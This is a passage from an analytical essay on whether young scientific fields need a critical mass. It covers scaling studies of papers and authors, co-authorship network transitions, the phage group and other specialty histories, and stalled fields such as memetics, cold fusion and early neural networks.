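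They then estimated how the chance that a region attracts the next arrival depends on k, the number of researchers who have already published there. If a region needed a critical mass, its chance should stay low while k is small and rise sharply once k passes some number. Instead, the chance rose smoothly in proportion to

k^α

with α at about 0.79 for semiconductors and the Internet and 0.84 for stem cells. At 0.79, a region with 50 researchers is about six times as likely to attract the next arrival as a region with five. This is cumulative advantage, in which places that are ahead tend to stay ahead, but it is weaker than strict proportionality, which would make the larger region ten times as likely. Servedio and colleagues fitted α to regions with up to 60 researchers. That range includes every critical mass in Kenna and Berche's results, and the curve has no visible bend at any of them.

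Regions that entered a field early usually kept their lead. Latecomers grew faster in relative terms, but from such small numbers that they rarely caught up. The exception was China, whose regions entered semiconductor research in the late 1970s, after other regions had produced about 90,000 papers. By 2007, more researchers had published there than in California. To simulate this growth, Servedio and colleagues had to raise α for Chinese regions from 0.79 to 0.915. They suggest that active hiring, heavy funding and the return of scientists trained abroad made China more attractive. This change took decades but didn't require China to reach a particular size first.

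This is good evidence against a tipping point in where researchers settle once a field is growing. It is much weaker evidence that groups need no minimum size, because k counts everyone who has ever published in a region. A region could lose all its semiconductor researchers and keep the same k, and a k of 30 could mean one group of 30 or ten groups of three.

The study also doesn't show whether a whole field needs a minimum number of people to get started. Its model takes each person's arrival as given and predicts only which region they will choose. All three fields became large, so the data include no field that failed to attract enough people.

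### Papers and authors in growing fields

Whole fields have left a longer record in their publications. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, compared the number of papers published in a field each year with the number of authors who entered it that year. In all six fields they studied, the relation was close to

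new papers = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. (This is a different α from the one for regions.) The last column of the table shows what each exponent implies for papers per new author if twice as many authors enter.

| Field | Scaling exponent | Change in papers per new author |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, from about 1995 | 1.37 | +29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | +25% |
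| Cosmic inflation | 1.28 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | −9% |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | −14% |

Four of the six fields therefore had increasing returns, measured in papers. Quantum computing comes closest to an S-curve with a slow start. It attracted only a few authors for more than twenty years, and until about 1994 its exponent was 1.00, so papers grew in proportion to authors. The exponent then jumped to 1.37, soon after physicists and computer scientists had found algorithms that would make a quantum computer faster than an ordinary one at certain tasks and had begun to demonstrate the technology in experiments.

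The discoveries are a simpler explanation for the jump than a critical mass of researchers, though critical mass could also have produced it. The discoveries gave people new problems to work on and attracted newcomers to the field at the same time. A funder who had doubled the number of researchers in 1985 might have brought about the discoveries sooner, or might have paid for twice as many papers of the earlier kind. We can't tell from the exponent which would have happened.

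Funding may also explain part of the pattern. Bettencourt and colleagues expected theoretical physics to have the highest exponents, because a theorist needs little equipment to get started. Carbon nanotubes and quantum computing had higher ones, and Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that intense funding and media attention may be the reason. If each researcher's budget grows as a field expands, papers per researcher can rise even if the additional researchers don't help one another.

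Comparing papers by everyone in a field with the number of new authors alone can also be misleading. Suppose that everyone who joins a field writes one paper a year and never leaves. If 10 people join in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and 40 in the fourth, the field produces 10, 30, 60 and 100 papers. From the first year to the fourth, the number of new authors grows fourfold and the number of papers tenfold, which gives an exponent of about 1.7 even though nobody has become more productive.

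The build-up of experienced authors raises the exponent more in fields where people stay longer. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that researchers published on nanotubes for about ten years and on cosmic strings for only about six months, which fits the higher exponent for nanotubes. But quantum computing had the highest exponent, and people stayed in it for less than a year. So the build-up probably inflates some of the exponents, but it can't account for all of them.

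Two of Bettencourt and colleagues' own examples cast doubt on their interpretation that an exponent below 1 is typically a sign of a dying subject. The number of authors working on H5N1 influenza was growing fast and showed no sign of levelling off. Prion research had the lowest exponent of the six fields, but the discovery behind it won Stanley Prusiner a Nobel Prize. Biomedical papers may instead need more people as the questions become more ambitious.

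### A comparison across established subfields

*Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares many subfields of different sizes instead of following a few fields over time. It covers more than a million papers in physics, mathematics and economics, using each discipline's subject codes. The scaling exponents were 1.036 in physics, 1.074 in mathematics and 1.010 in economics. A subfield with ten times as many authors therefore has about 9% more papers per author in physics, 19% more in mathematics and 2% more in economics.

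These increasing returns are slight, and they disappear with a different measure of effort. The figures above count each author once. When Dong and colleagues counted authors once for each paper they wrote, all three exponents fell below 1, to 0.877, 0.962 and 0.947. The first method gives a physicist who wrote one paper on a topic the same weight as a specialist of twenty years. If authors in larger subfields spend more of their time on the subject, the first method understates the effort those subfields receive, and returns to effort may be constant or falling.

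Large collaborations also affect the results. Excluding papers with more than ten authors raises the exponent for physics from 1.036 to 1.091. The excluded papers are mostly from work at particle accelerators, where one result can need hundreds of people. Whether increasing returns in physics appear noticeable or negligible therefore depends partly on which kind of physics one includes.

Authors in larger subfields also received more citations each, with exponents between 1.09 and 1.16. But researchers tend to cite work in their own subfield, so a paper in a larger subfield has more people who might cite it. Some small subfields did very well for their size. Classical general relativity, for example, ranked about 200th among physics subfields by number of authors, but third for papers once Dong and colleagues adjusted for size.

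These exponents differ from those for quantum computing and nanotubes as one would expect if discoveries and money drove the growth of young fields. Subfields of different sizes at one time don't differ in discoveries and money as systematically as a single field does before and after a breakthrough. Most of these subfields were established long ago, so the comparison may also miss increasing returns that occur only in a field's first years.

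### When a field's authors form one network

The way people work together might change even if the number of papers per author doesn't. Co-authorship networks can show such a change, because separate clusters of co-authors often merge into one as a field grows. Network scientists call the merged cluster the giant connected component. According to *Who is the best connected scientist?*, it contains about 80% or 90% of the authors in most large scientific databases.

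The table gives the number of authors at which the clusters joined in Bettencourt and Kaiser's nine fields. It also includes cold fusion, from an earlier report in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008).

| Field | Authors when the network formed | Authors by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | 66,629 |
| Prions and scrapie | 61 | 14,620 |
| Cosmic inflation | 114 | 3,410 |
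| Carbon nanotubes | 157 | 4,190 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 7,518 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 | 2,292 |
| String theory | 915 | 25,022 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 333,990 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 36,984 |
| Cold fusion | never | 1,637 |

Even within theoretical physics, string theory needed eight times as many authors as cosmic inflation to reach the transition. The average number of co-authors at that point varied much less across the nine fields, from 1.65 in cosmic inflation to 4.01 in carbon nanotubes. The number of links between people therefore seems to matter more than the number of people. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers provide many of these links, because they move to a new university every few years and publish with people at each one.

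Cold fusion had 1,637 authors, over seven times as many as cosmic strings had when its network formed, and more than every other field in the table except sustainability science. This was evidently not enough to produce a connected field. Its authors stayed in separate clusters, and their average number of co-authors didn't rise as the field grew. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of any solid experimental or theoretical proof that the effect existed.

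*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009), the published version of the report, suggests that pathological fields in general seem never to go through the transition. Cold fusion is the only such field in the data, so this is a hypothesis at best. Going through the transition certainly does not guarantee a breakthrough. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that collections as broad as all American patents can form a giant component without being a single field, and they conclude that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

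A giant component may not even be necessary for a field to succeed. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* used software to sort condensed-matter physics papers into 50 topics. In 22 of them, authors formed a large, densely connected network, and in 17 they formed a looser one that was still spreading out. Nine topics had little or no sign of a giant component, including surface chemistry and the mechanical properties of materials, though neither is a failed field. In a second database with better coverage of experimental work, the same study found that ten experimental topics did form large networks. Some fields may therefore look fragmented only because the data are incomplete.

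The choice of papers can also change a field's apparent size. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 25,464 authors in carbon nanotube research up to 2005 in their report, but 4,190 up to 2011 in a later paper. A cumulative total can't fall, so they must have defined the field differently each time. With another definition, the network might have formed at a size quite different from 157.

All these networks treat two people who once wrote a paper together as permanently connected. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* tried removing a link if the pair didn't publish together again within a few years. In quantum computing, the giant component survived almost unchanged with a limit of five or ten years. In another topic, it formed much more slowly and began to break up with a limit of two or five years. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee,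 Goh and colleagues, 2010) found that the giant component in its theoretical-physics fields was robust to the loss of links. A connected network therefore doesn't always indicate a lasting community, since it can depend on old collaborations.

The number of papers alone doesn't explain the transition. Thousands of condensed-matter papers chosen at random didn't produce the same pattern, so the people working on a topic are more closely connected than chance would make them. But there is little sign that a field becomes more productive when its network forms. In five of Bettencourt and colleagues' six fields, a single exponent fits the whole period, although a change could be hard to detect among the first hundred or so authors. In the sixth, quantum computing, authors began to have more co-authors at about the time that papers per new author began to rise. Both changes followed the new algorithms,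 which suggests that shared ideas brought people together and gave them more to publish.

### What happens when a funder adds people

In all this evidence, people chose where to work, and departments and funders chose whom to support. They presumably favoured places that already looked promising. A funder who deliberately adds people to a small field may get a different result, because the field may lack the discovery that attracted people elsewhere. The new researchers may also be less interested in the subject than those who join without being paid to switch.

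Suppose that 50 people enter field A after a breakthrough and its output triples. A funder then pays 50 people to enter field B, which has had no breakthrough, and its output rises by half. A study of field A alone would find strongly increasing returns. A funder who used the exponent from that study to forecast field B's output would expect too large an increase.

The data lack a comparison between similar groups that grew by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their quality. Suppose a funder had 40 equally good applications from groups of four to eight people, and enough money for 20 posts. It could choose the 20 groups by lottery and compare all 40 several years later. If the groups that received a post improved by more than one extra person's work would explain, collaboration would be the likely reason. Such a test would be much harder to run on whole fields, because few are alike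 and a field may need decades to show results.

The test would also need a better measure of value than any of these studies uses. Even the British grades show only what other scientists think of a group's research. Co-authorship is a worse measure, since people can also write useless papers together.

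## How a specialty forms

Counts of papers and authors show that a field has grown, but not what its first members were doing. Sociologists have tried to find out from the histories of individual specialties (communities of researchers with shared questions, methods, training and channels of communication). Their accounts bear on the dispute about returns because each view in that dispute implies something different about what early work achieves. Early researchers might be solving the easiest problems, building things that later researchers will need, or mainly giving one another a reason to stay in the field.

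### Mullins's four stages

In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins divided the growth of a specialty into four stages. He based them on the phage group, biologists and physicists who helped to found molecular biology by studying bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) describes the stages in detail and criticises them.

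In the normal stage, at least two established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way, but they may never have met. They train no students in the subject and usually have other commitments. In the network stage, they talk regularly in pairs and threes and begin to recruit one another. Mullins thought a network needs a research breakthrough to go further. If the network succeeds, its members eventually agree on a programme for what work to do and how.

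A cluster forms when people gather at one or a few institutions, normally at least three people with PhDs and some graduate students. They think of themselves as a group, and outsiders often have a name for them. The cluster becomes a specialty once it has a regular way of training people and recruiting them into posts in the subject. By then its students have taken jobs elsewhere, and much of the community spirit has gone.

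This sequence starts with conversation and ends with permanent posts. A cluster can start with a handful of people, and Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose ideas Mullins built on, thought that a community undergoing a scientific revolution might have fewer than 25 members. Both figures are far below the size at which most fields' co-authorship networks join up.

Mullins, who also studied such "coherent groups" with Belver Griffith, believed that most groups have no effect on the course of science. He suggested that the main difference between these groups and the ones that do have an effect is whether a new theoretical approach guides their members or they simply move from one research problem to the next. If so, adding people to a network without such an approach may do little good.

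### The phage group

The group's leading figure was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who emigrated to the United States. By Harvey's account, Delbrück and several other physicists decided in 1933–34 that the future of their part of physics lay in biology. Biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers were already studying large biological molecules but had little contact with one another, a situation Mullins calls the normal stage.

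One of the group's best results came when it had hardly any members. The biologist Salvador Luria wrote to Delbrück with a way to test whether bacteria become resistant to phages by mutation, and two weeks later Delbrück had worked out the mathematical theory. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), their experiments, published in 1943, showed that the resistant bacteria were mutants that had arisen before exposure to the phage. Luria and Delbrück needed no institute or training programme for this, so returns to the earliest effort were not low in every respect.

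Until 1944, most phage researchers used phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so they couldn't easily compare or combine their results. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* ranks the introduction of these phages among the most important advances in the history of phage biology.

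The phage treaty fits the coordination view better than the setup-cost view. Researchers already had phages but had not agreed on which ones to use. A laboratory would have gained little by being the only one to adopt T1 to T7, but once eight laboratories had adopted them, a ninth could compare its results with those of all eight.

Training took more work. Delbrück realised in the early 1940s that the usual arrangements would not produce students quickly enough to keep up the momentum of the first discoveries. The solution was a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, the Long Island laboratory where the group already spent its summers. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) reports that the course ran every year for 26 years, starting in 1945. Applicants to the first course had to know some calculus and pass a test in multiplying and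 dividing large numbers.

About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is nearly one in four, which seems high for a summer course, although some of the 30 would probably have entered the field anyway. More than 400 people had attended by the time the courses ended.

Eight people attended Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and ran there annually until 1981, with hundreds of participants. According to Cobb (2013), 272 scientists attended a 1953 symposium there on viruses, which focused mainly on recent phage discoveries. The phage group itself was smaller, since the symposium covered viruses in general.

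The group grew without a stable core. Mullins found that over 40% of its members were physicists, that most of the earliest members soon left, and that recruitment was highest during the network stage. At any one time, members worked largely in groups of two or three. A head count would therefore have been a poor measure of the group's accumulated expertise. The shared phages, the course and the published results lasted even as members left.

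Harvey objects that people identified the phage group as a group only in retrospect, so Mullins had to decide who belonged to it. *Phage Takes* quotes Delbrück as recalling that it "wasn't much of a group" and that its members were united mainly by telling one another what they were doing. Harvey also thinks that Mullins makes a deliberate recruitment campaign look like natural growth. If the stages happened because Delbrück planned them, a field without someone like him may stay at the network stage indefinitely, even if it tries to copy the phage group.

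Mullins later applied the four stages to American sociology, with less success. Harvey, who had studied the Chicago school of sociology, judged Mullins's account of the school seriously inaccurate, partly because it grouped people with different ideas together. A historian who interprets the stages loosely can probably fit them to almost any successful field.

### Leaders, centres, money and opposition

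In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) compared new fields and schools of thought to social movements. They define a movement as an organised attempt to change what researchers in an area believe or do, against the expectations of their colleagues. Muehlhauser (2014) quotes their four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Movements are more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. They are more likely to succeed if they have access to resources such as funding, jobs and rare equipment, and to places where members can spend time with potential recruits. Their success also depends on presenting their ideas in ways that address other researchers' concerns.

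Radio astronomy in Britain, the subject of David Edge and Michael Mulkay's *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), is a useful comparison. Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, discovered radio waves from our galaxy in the early 1930s, and Grote Reber later mapped them with a home-made telescope. Astronomers took little notice. The field began to grow quickly at Cambridge through people such as Martin Ryle. According to Cavendish Astrophysics' *A Brief History of Radio Astronomy in Cambridge*, Ryle had joined an established Cambridge group that studied the upper atmosphere before working on radar during the war.

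Mullins thought a specialty needed someone to organise it, while Frickel and Gross emphasise the status of the people who are dissatisfied. The history of the phage group supports Mullins on how a specialty starts, since Delbrück set up the treaty, the course and the meetings. In the early 1950s Delbrück turned to studying how a fungus responds to light, but the course and meetings carried on for decades. A specialty may therefore need an organiser for only a few years.

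They also differ on whether a specialty needs a single location. Mullins's cluster needs a centre where people train students and do research together. Frickel and Gross require only sustained contact with potential recruits, which could happen in several places. Cold Spring Harbor fell between the two, since most of the group came for the summer and worked at different universities for the rest of the year. Its example suggests that funders may be able to give a scattered field a centre without building a permanent one.

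Mullins recognised that a specialty needs money but, as Harvey complains, did not try to explain how researchers get it. Frickel and Gross make resources one of their main conditions. The claim that money helps is hard to dispute but also hard to test, because promising movements attract money. The British pioneers of radio astronomy had learned to work with radio equipment at the military's expense, so the new field inherited skills that would otherwise have been a large setup cost. The phage group, by contrast, had to train its own recruits.

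The clearest disagreement is over opposition. Frickel and Gross define a movement partly by conflict, since its practices are contentious and its members compete with others for attention and jobs. Jansky and Reber, however, met indifference. Indifference may be easier to deal with than hostility, because newcomers from another discipline can work without having to persuade anyone. Researchers who face hostility have to spend part of their early effort winning an argument, which produces no findings.

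Frickel told Muehlhauser that scientists are largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. Good ideas are necessary, but the ones that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances. Frickel's main example was the dispute over climate change, in which climate change deniers organised first and blocked policy. People can recruit, raise money and win influence for a false view, so a movement's success is a bad measure of its value.

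### The rise and fall of 72 fields

Frickel acknowledged that case studies reveal little about how movements emerge in general, and wanted more comparisons. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) compared 175 fields using about 1.46 million papers posted by 2018 on arXiv, an online repository used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Authors label each paper they post there with one or more of these fields. Singh and colleagues calculated each field's share of all the papers posted each year.

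They kept the 72 fields that had been active for at least ten years and had a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. To compare fast and slow fields, they fitted each one with a Gumbel distribution, a curve that rises quickly and falls more slowly:

share = (1/w) × e^(−s) × e^(−e^(−s)), where s = (t − p)/w

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, p is the year of its peak and w measures how spread out the curve is. The rescaled time s is zero at every field's peak. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields well.

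Singh and colleagues then divided the curve into five stages, at the points where 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84% of its total area has accumulated. In a field where p is 10 years and w is 4, the creation stage lasts until about year 5, adoption until year 8, the peak stage until year 11 and early decay until year 17, followed by late decay. The table compares the first and last stages.

| Average | Creation | Late decay |
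|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields in which an author has published | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers an author has posted in total | 55 | 27 |
| How far through those papers the author was | 8% | 60% |

Early papers also combined fields that were further apart. This looks like the phage group, where small teams of people from different disciplines gave way to larger teams of specialists. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) reconstructed fields automatically from digital libraries and likewise found that fields become more cohesive after they emerge.

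However, the stages describe the history of a field's arXiv label, which may be much shorter than the history of the field. Of the 72 fields, the mathematics field with the most papers is combinatorics, which is centuries older than arXiv. Singh and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the study that arXiv's administrators consider the size of a community before creating a label for it, so a group of eight people meeting in Nashville would not have had one.

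Most of the labels also date from arXiv's first years, so a field's creation stage usually falls when arXiv itself was new. An eminent physicist posting there for the first time would count as starting a career. Authors who joined early also had longer to accumulate papers. Singh and colleagues compared their results with results from shuffling papers between stages, but shuffling mixes the years as well as the stages, so the comparison can't separate the effects of a field's age from those of arXiv's age. The finding that early authors were at the start of their careers is therefore weak evidence against Frickel and Gross's emphasis on high-status founders.

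A field in decay can still be growing, because the number of papers on arXiv doubles about every six years. A field whose share falls by 30% in that time still publishes 40% more papers a year. Singh and colleagues excluded fields with several peaks or a peak too near the end of the data, so their study can't show that most fields rise and fall once.

### From stages to returns

Two of Singh and colleagues' results come closer to measuring value. Papers received the most citations if they appeared in the adoption stage, after the field's beginning but before its peak, as one would expect if returns rose and then fell. But papers were most disruptive (later work cited them without citing what they built on) in the creation stage and became steadily less so, which makes the earliest work the best by that measure.

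Neither result is conclusive. A paper that appears just before a field expands will have many potential readers over the next few years, so it may be cited more than an equally good paper from the creation stage. The disruption scores count only citations between papers on arXiv. When arXiv was new, most of the work a paper built on wasn't on the site, so citations to that work weren't counted, which would have made early papers look disruptive. Singh and colleagues warn against treating their results as causal.

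An S-shaped growth curve is also easy to mistake for an S-shaped returns curve. In the 1970s the sociologist Diana Crane argued that specialties grow along a logistic curve. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, quotes the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's objection that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well. Other critics suspected that the shape depended on which papers one counted, since a specialty has no natural boundary.

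Even a perfect logistic curve over time would give no information about returns to effort. Suppose a field has 10 researchers in its first five years, then 40, 100, 160 and 190 in the next four five-year periods, and that each produces one result per period. The number of results per period follows an S-shape over time, but returns to effort are constant because every researcher adds the same amount.

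Mullins's stages have the same limitation. They describe how people find one another, agree on methods and obtain posts, and some of these steps could plausibly make later work more productive. The treaty probably did, and so did the course if its graduates achieved more than they would have without it. But to show that marginal value rose, someone would have to compare what an additional researcher achieved before and after each step. Luria and Delbrück's experiment suggests that the comparison might or might not show a rise. Also, the phage group and British radio astronomy both succeeded, so their histories can't show how often people take the same steps and fail.

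## Young fields that stalled

Knowing what failed fields did can change the lesson drawn from successful ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 young fields succeed, and that 18 of those 20 ran a summer course like the phage group's. If 72 of the 80 failures also ran one, the success rate is 20% with or without a course. If only 20 of the failures did, the success rate is 47% with a course and 3% without. Anyone who studied only the 20 successes couldn't tell these two situations apart. Drawing lessons only from successes is known as survivorship bias.

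Memetics, cold fusion and early neural network research are too small a sample for estimating success rates, but their histories show what each field lacked when it stalled and whether more people or money would have helped.

### Memetics

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a belief, that spreads as people copy it. Memetics was the attempt to build a science on this idea. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) reports that the *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005, published 41 original studies (about five a year) and closed for lack of good submissions.

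Memeticists never agreed on what a meme was. Some thought memes were information stored in the brain, or electrical states of neurons. Others thought they were objects such as pots, knives and written words, partly because researchers can count objects. Susan Blackmore, a leading memeticist, defined a meme as anything that people pass on by imitation, without specifying where memes are located. A finding about neurons neither supports nor contradicts a finding about pots, so studies could not easily build on one another.

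Blackmore's defence was that Darwin had worked out natural selection without knowing about genes. The success of a rival theory supports this argument. Gene-culture coevolution theory also began in the 1970s and treats culture as something that evolves, but its researchers mostly ignored the question of what units of culture are made of. They began with mathematical models of when it pays to learn from others, and later tested the predictions. In one experiment, people copied whoever had been most successful, and if everyone had done equally well, they copied the most common strategy.

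So memetics could have managed without an agreed unit. Its more serious problem was a lack of testable predictions, which Chvaja traces to the field's origins. Dawkins introduced memes to illustrate an argument about genes, and most memeticists then emphasised that memes can spread without benefiting the people who carry them. That made it hard to predict which practices would spread where. The memeticists' rivals assumed that the ability to learn from others was usually useful, which gave them something to test.

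Comparing two theories of the same age and subject is more informative than studying either alone. However, Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it, and acknowledges that other causes may have contributed. For example, much of memetics appeared in popular books without peer review.

Some participants reached similar conclusions. Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, warned that the field had reached "a crunch point" and had to become more than a conceptual framework. Edmonds, one of the journal's editors, also wrote an article in its last issue on why memetics had failed to produce substantive results. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) judged that article still valid ten years later. Blackmore (2005), in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, was more optimistic, arguing that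 research in other fields had confirmed several key predictions. But by 2019 Blackmore was asking whether any testable prediction distinguished memetics from the usual theory of cultural evolution.

In *The Case for Memetics*, Stewart-Williams cites a 2019 paper which argued that witch-hunting spread in early modern Europe because the idea was good at spreading, rather than because it benefited anyone. He admits that memetics has led to little research of this kind, and guesses that perhaps 95% of the science of cultural evolution can do without the claim that ideas can spread this way.

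Memetics was small, and the students of its leading figures rarely took it up, but its small size was probably more a result of its lack of findings than the cause. Gene-culture coevolution theory was also small at first, and its early models came mainly from two pairs of researchers. Memetics also had plenty of attention. Jesiek found in a thesis on its history that it developed in popular culture before it gained much academic standing.

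### Cold fusion

Cold fusion attracted many more people. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature, in palladium loaded with deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, a sympathetic account, reports that the US Naval Research Laboratory called one of its scientists the next day to discuss it. Three Navy laboratories and NASA scientists investigated cold fusion. Later support included a $10 million programme at the Department of Energy and another at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

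Other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the cold fusion result, and within months most scientists had rejected it. Supporters carried on, and by 2019 they had held more than 20 international conferences and had a journal in its 29th volume. The field had money and 1,637 authors, but their co-authorship network remained fragmented.

According to the science writer Philip Ball, a few believers still insist that cold fusion only needs careful experiments and adequate funding. Google paid for a good test of that claim, spending about $10 million on a team from several respected institutions. The team's paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019), reported no evidence of the effect.

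Failed attempts to reproduce cold fusion don't completely rule it out. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* explains that researchers in the 1990s reported excess heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen, which is difficult to maintain. The Google team couldn't create the required conditions in one of its experiments and considered the case still open. But if every failure can be blamed on not reaching the threshold, further failures will never settle the question. An experiment that kept the palladium above the threshold and found no heat would count strongly against the claim.

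The team's work later led to a small reactor, described in 2025, that fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loads more deuterium into the metal. Berlinguette's *The Thunderbird Reactor* reports that the cell raised the fusion rate by 15%. This doesn't confirm the 1989 claim, because the reactor relies on high-energy ions. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) notes that the reactor also uses far more energy than it produces.

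Work in this direction continued in 2026. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, describes an experiment suggesting that a metal's structure affects how deuterium fuses inside it. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering a related technique as a source of radiation. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) reports a thriving research programme on exotic atoms, but no solution to the energy crisis. Researchers can learn useful things about hydrogen in metals whether or not Pons and Fleischmann were right.

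### Neural networks

Neural network research also shrank sharply, but it recovered. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research publicised an early example, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which learned to classify simple images. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, its best-known critics, later estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with the idea.

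The dates show that the decline began before Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), which people often blame for it. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale, reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, in which he and Minsky are huntsmen sent to kill one of two sisters so that the other can keep DARPA's money.

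| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961 | A review notes that nobody has a general way to train networks with intermediate layers |
| About 1965 | Two of the three main American groups start to leave the field, and growth in US science funding slows |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons* |
| 1970 | A new rule requires military research funding to serve a military need |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident |
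| 1986 | David Rumelhart and colleagues publish a way to train networks with several layers |
| 1988 | DARPA announces a neural network programme |

The technical obstacle was quite specific. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The weights must then satisfy

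w₁ > t, w₂ > t, t ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

This is impossible, because the first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable rule for adjusting more than one layer of weights.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked hard to find a rule for training multilayer networks but failed. Widrow told Olazaran that this failure was the main reason for leaving the field. The group's learning rule for single-layer networks was much more successful in other fields, and engineers later used it in telephone modems. The group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also failed to train multilayer networks and began building a robot controlled by conventional programs.

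Criticism probably still played a part. Minsky had argued against perceptrons since the early 1960s and had advised the SRI group. Olazaran gives the controversy more weight than Widrow did, pointing out that *Perceptrons* proved limits only for single-layer networks. Its pessimism about more complex networks was an intuitive judgement, but people took the book as a verdict on the whole approach. That helps to explain why so few entered the field in the 1970s. Paul Werbos developed a training method in that decade similar to the one that later succeeded, but he met considerable resistance to applying it to neural networks.

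The effects of lost funding are harder to separate from those of a lack of progress. SRI's money was running out as its researchers were getting stuck. Rosenblatt wanted to build larger machines, but Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Denicoff also believed that any programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years. That turned out to be badly wrong for neural networks.

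More money might not have helped Rosenblatt much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron, thought a large machine would have been pointless because the necessary hardware didn't exist. Better computers later made it much easier to test networks by simulation. But a lack of computing power can't explain the whole delay, since Werbos worked out a training method in the 1970s. A lack of data explains even less, because the revival came more than twenty years before ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that later helped neural networks dominate image recognition.

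The successful method, back-propagation, starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. After its publication in 1986, the number of researchers in the field grew from about 200 to 1,200 in two years. The first big conference, in 1987, drew 1,500 people, compared with 60 at a meeting in 1985. DARPA's programme, worth $33 million over 28 months, came after most of this growth. The Office of Naval Research had supported Rumelhart's group earlier, when nobody knew whether its work would succeed.

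By then, researchers in the field had forgotten much of its earlier work. At a 1986 conference, a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963. Widrow, who was in the audience, had to raise a hand and introduce himself because nobody had recognised him.

### Stating a threshold in advance

On present evidence, cold fusion had no real effect to find. Memetics may have contained some truth, but it had few predictions of its own, and a rival approach explained much of the same behaviour. Neural network research began before a suitable training method was widely known. A few more theorists might have found or spread one sooner, but larger grants for bigger perceptrons would probably have achieved little.

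None of the three fields clearly failed for lack of people or money. Such failures may still be common, because a field that dissolves with four members leaves no journal and is unlikely to be written about by historians. People can study only the failed fields that grew large enough to notice, so the record of failures has survivorship bias too.

The claim that a field stalled because it "never reached critical mass" is testable only if researchers say beforehand how many people the field needs, what those people should achieve and by when. If researchers choose the threshold afterwards, the claim explains nothing, because they can put the threshold below 40 if a field of 40 people succeeds and above 1,637 if a field of 1,637 fails.

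Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a field has something to find. If it does, the funder expects 30 full-time researchers to have an 80% chance of producing a reproducible result within five years. If five years pass without such a result, the chance that there is something to find falls to 17%. Without a stated threshold for the number of researchers needed, the funder could decide that 30 were too few and keep its estimate at 50%.

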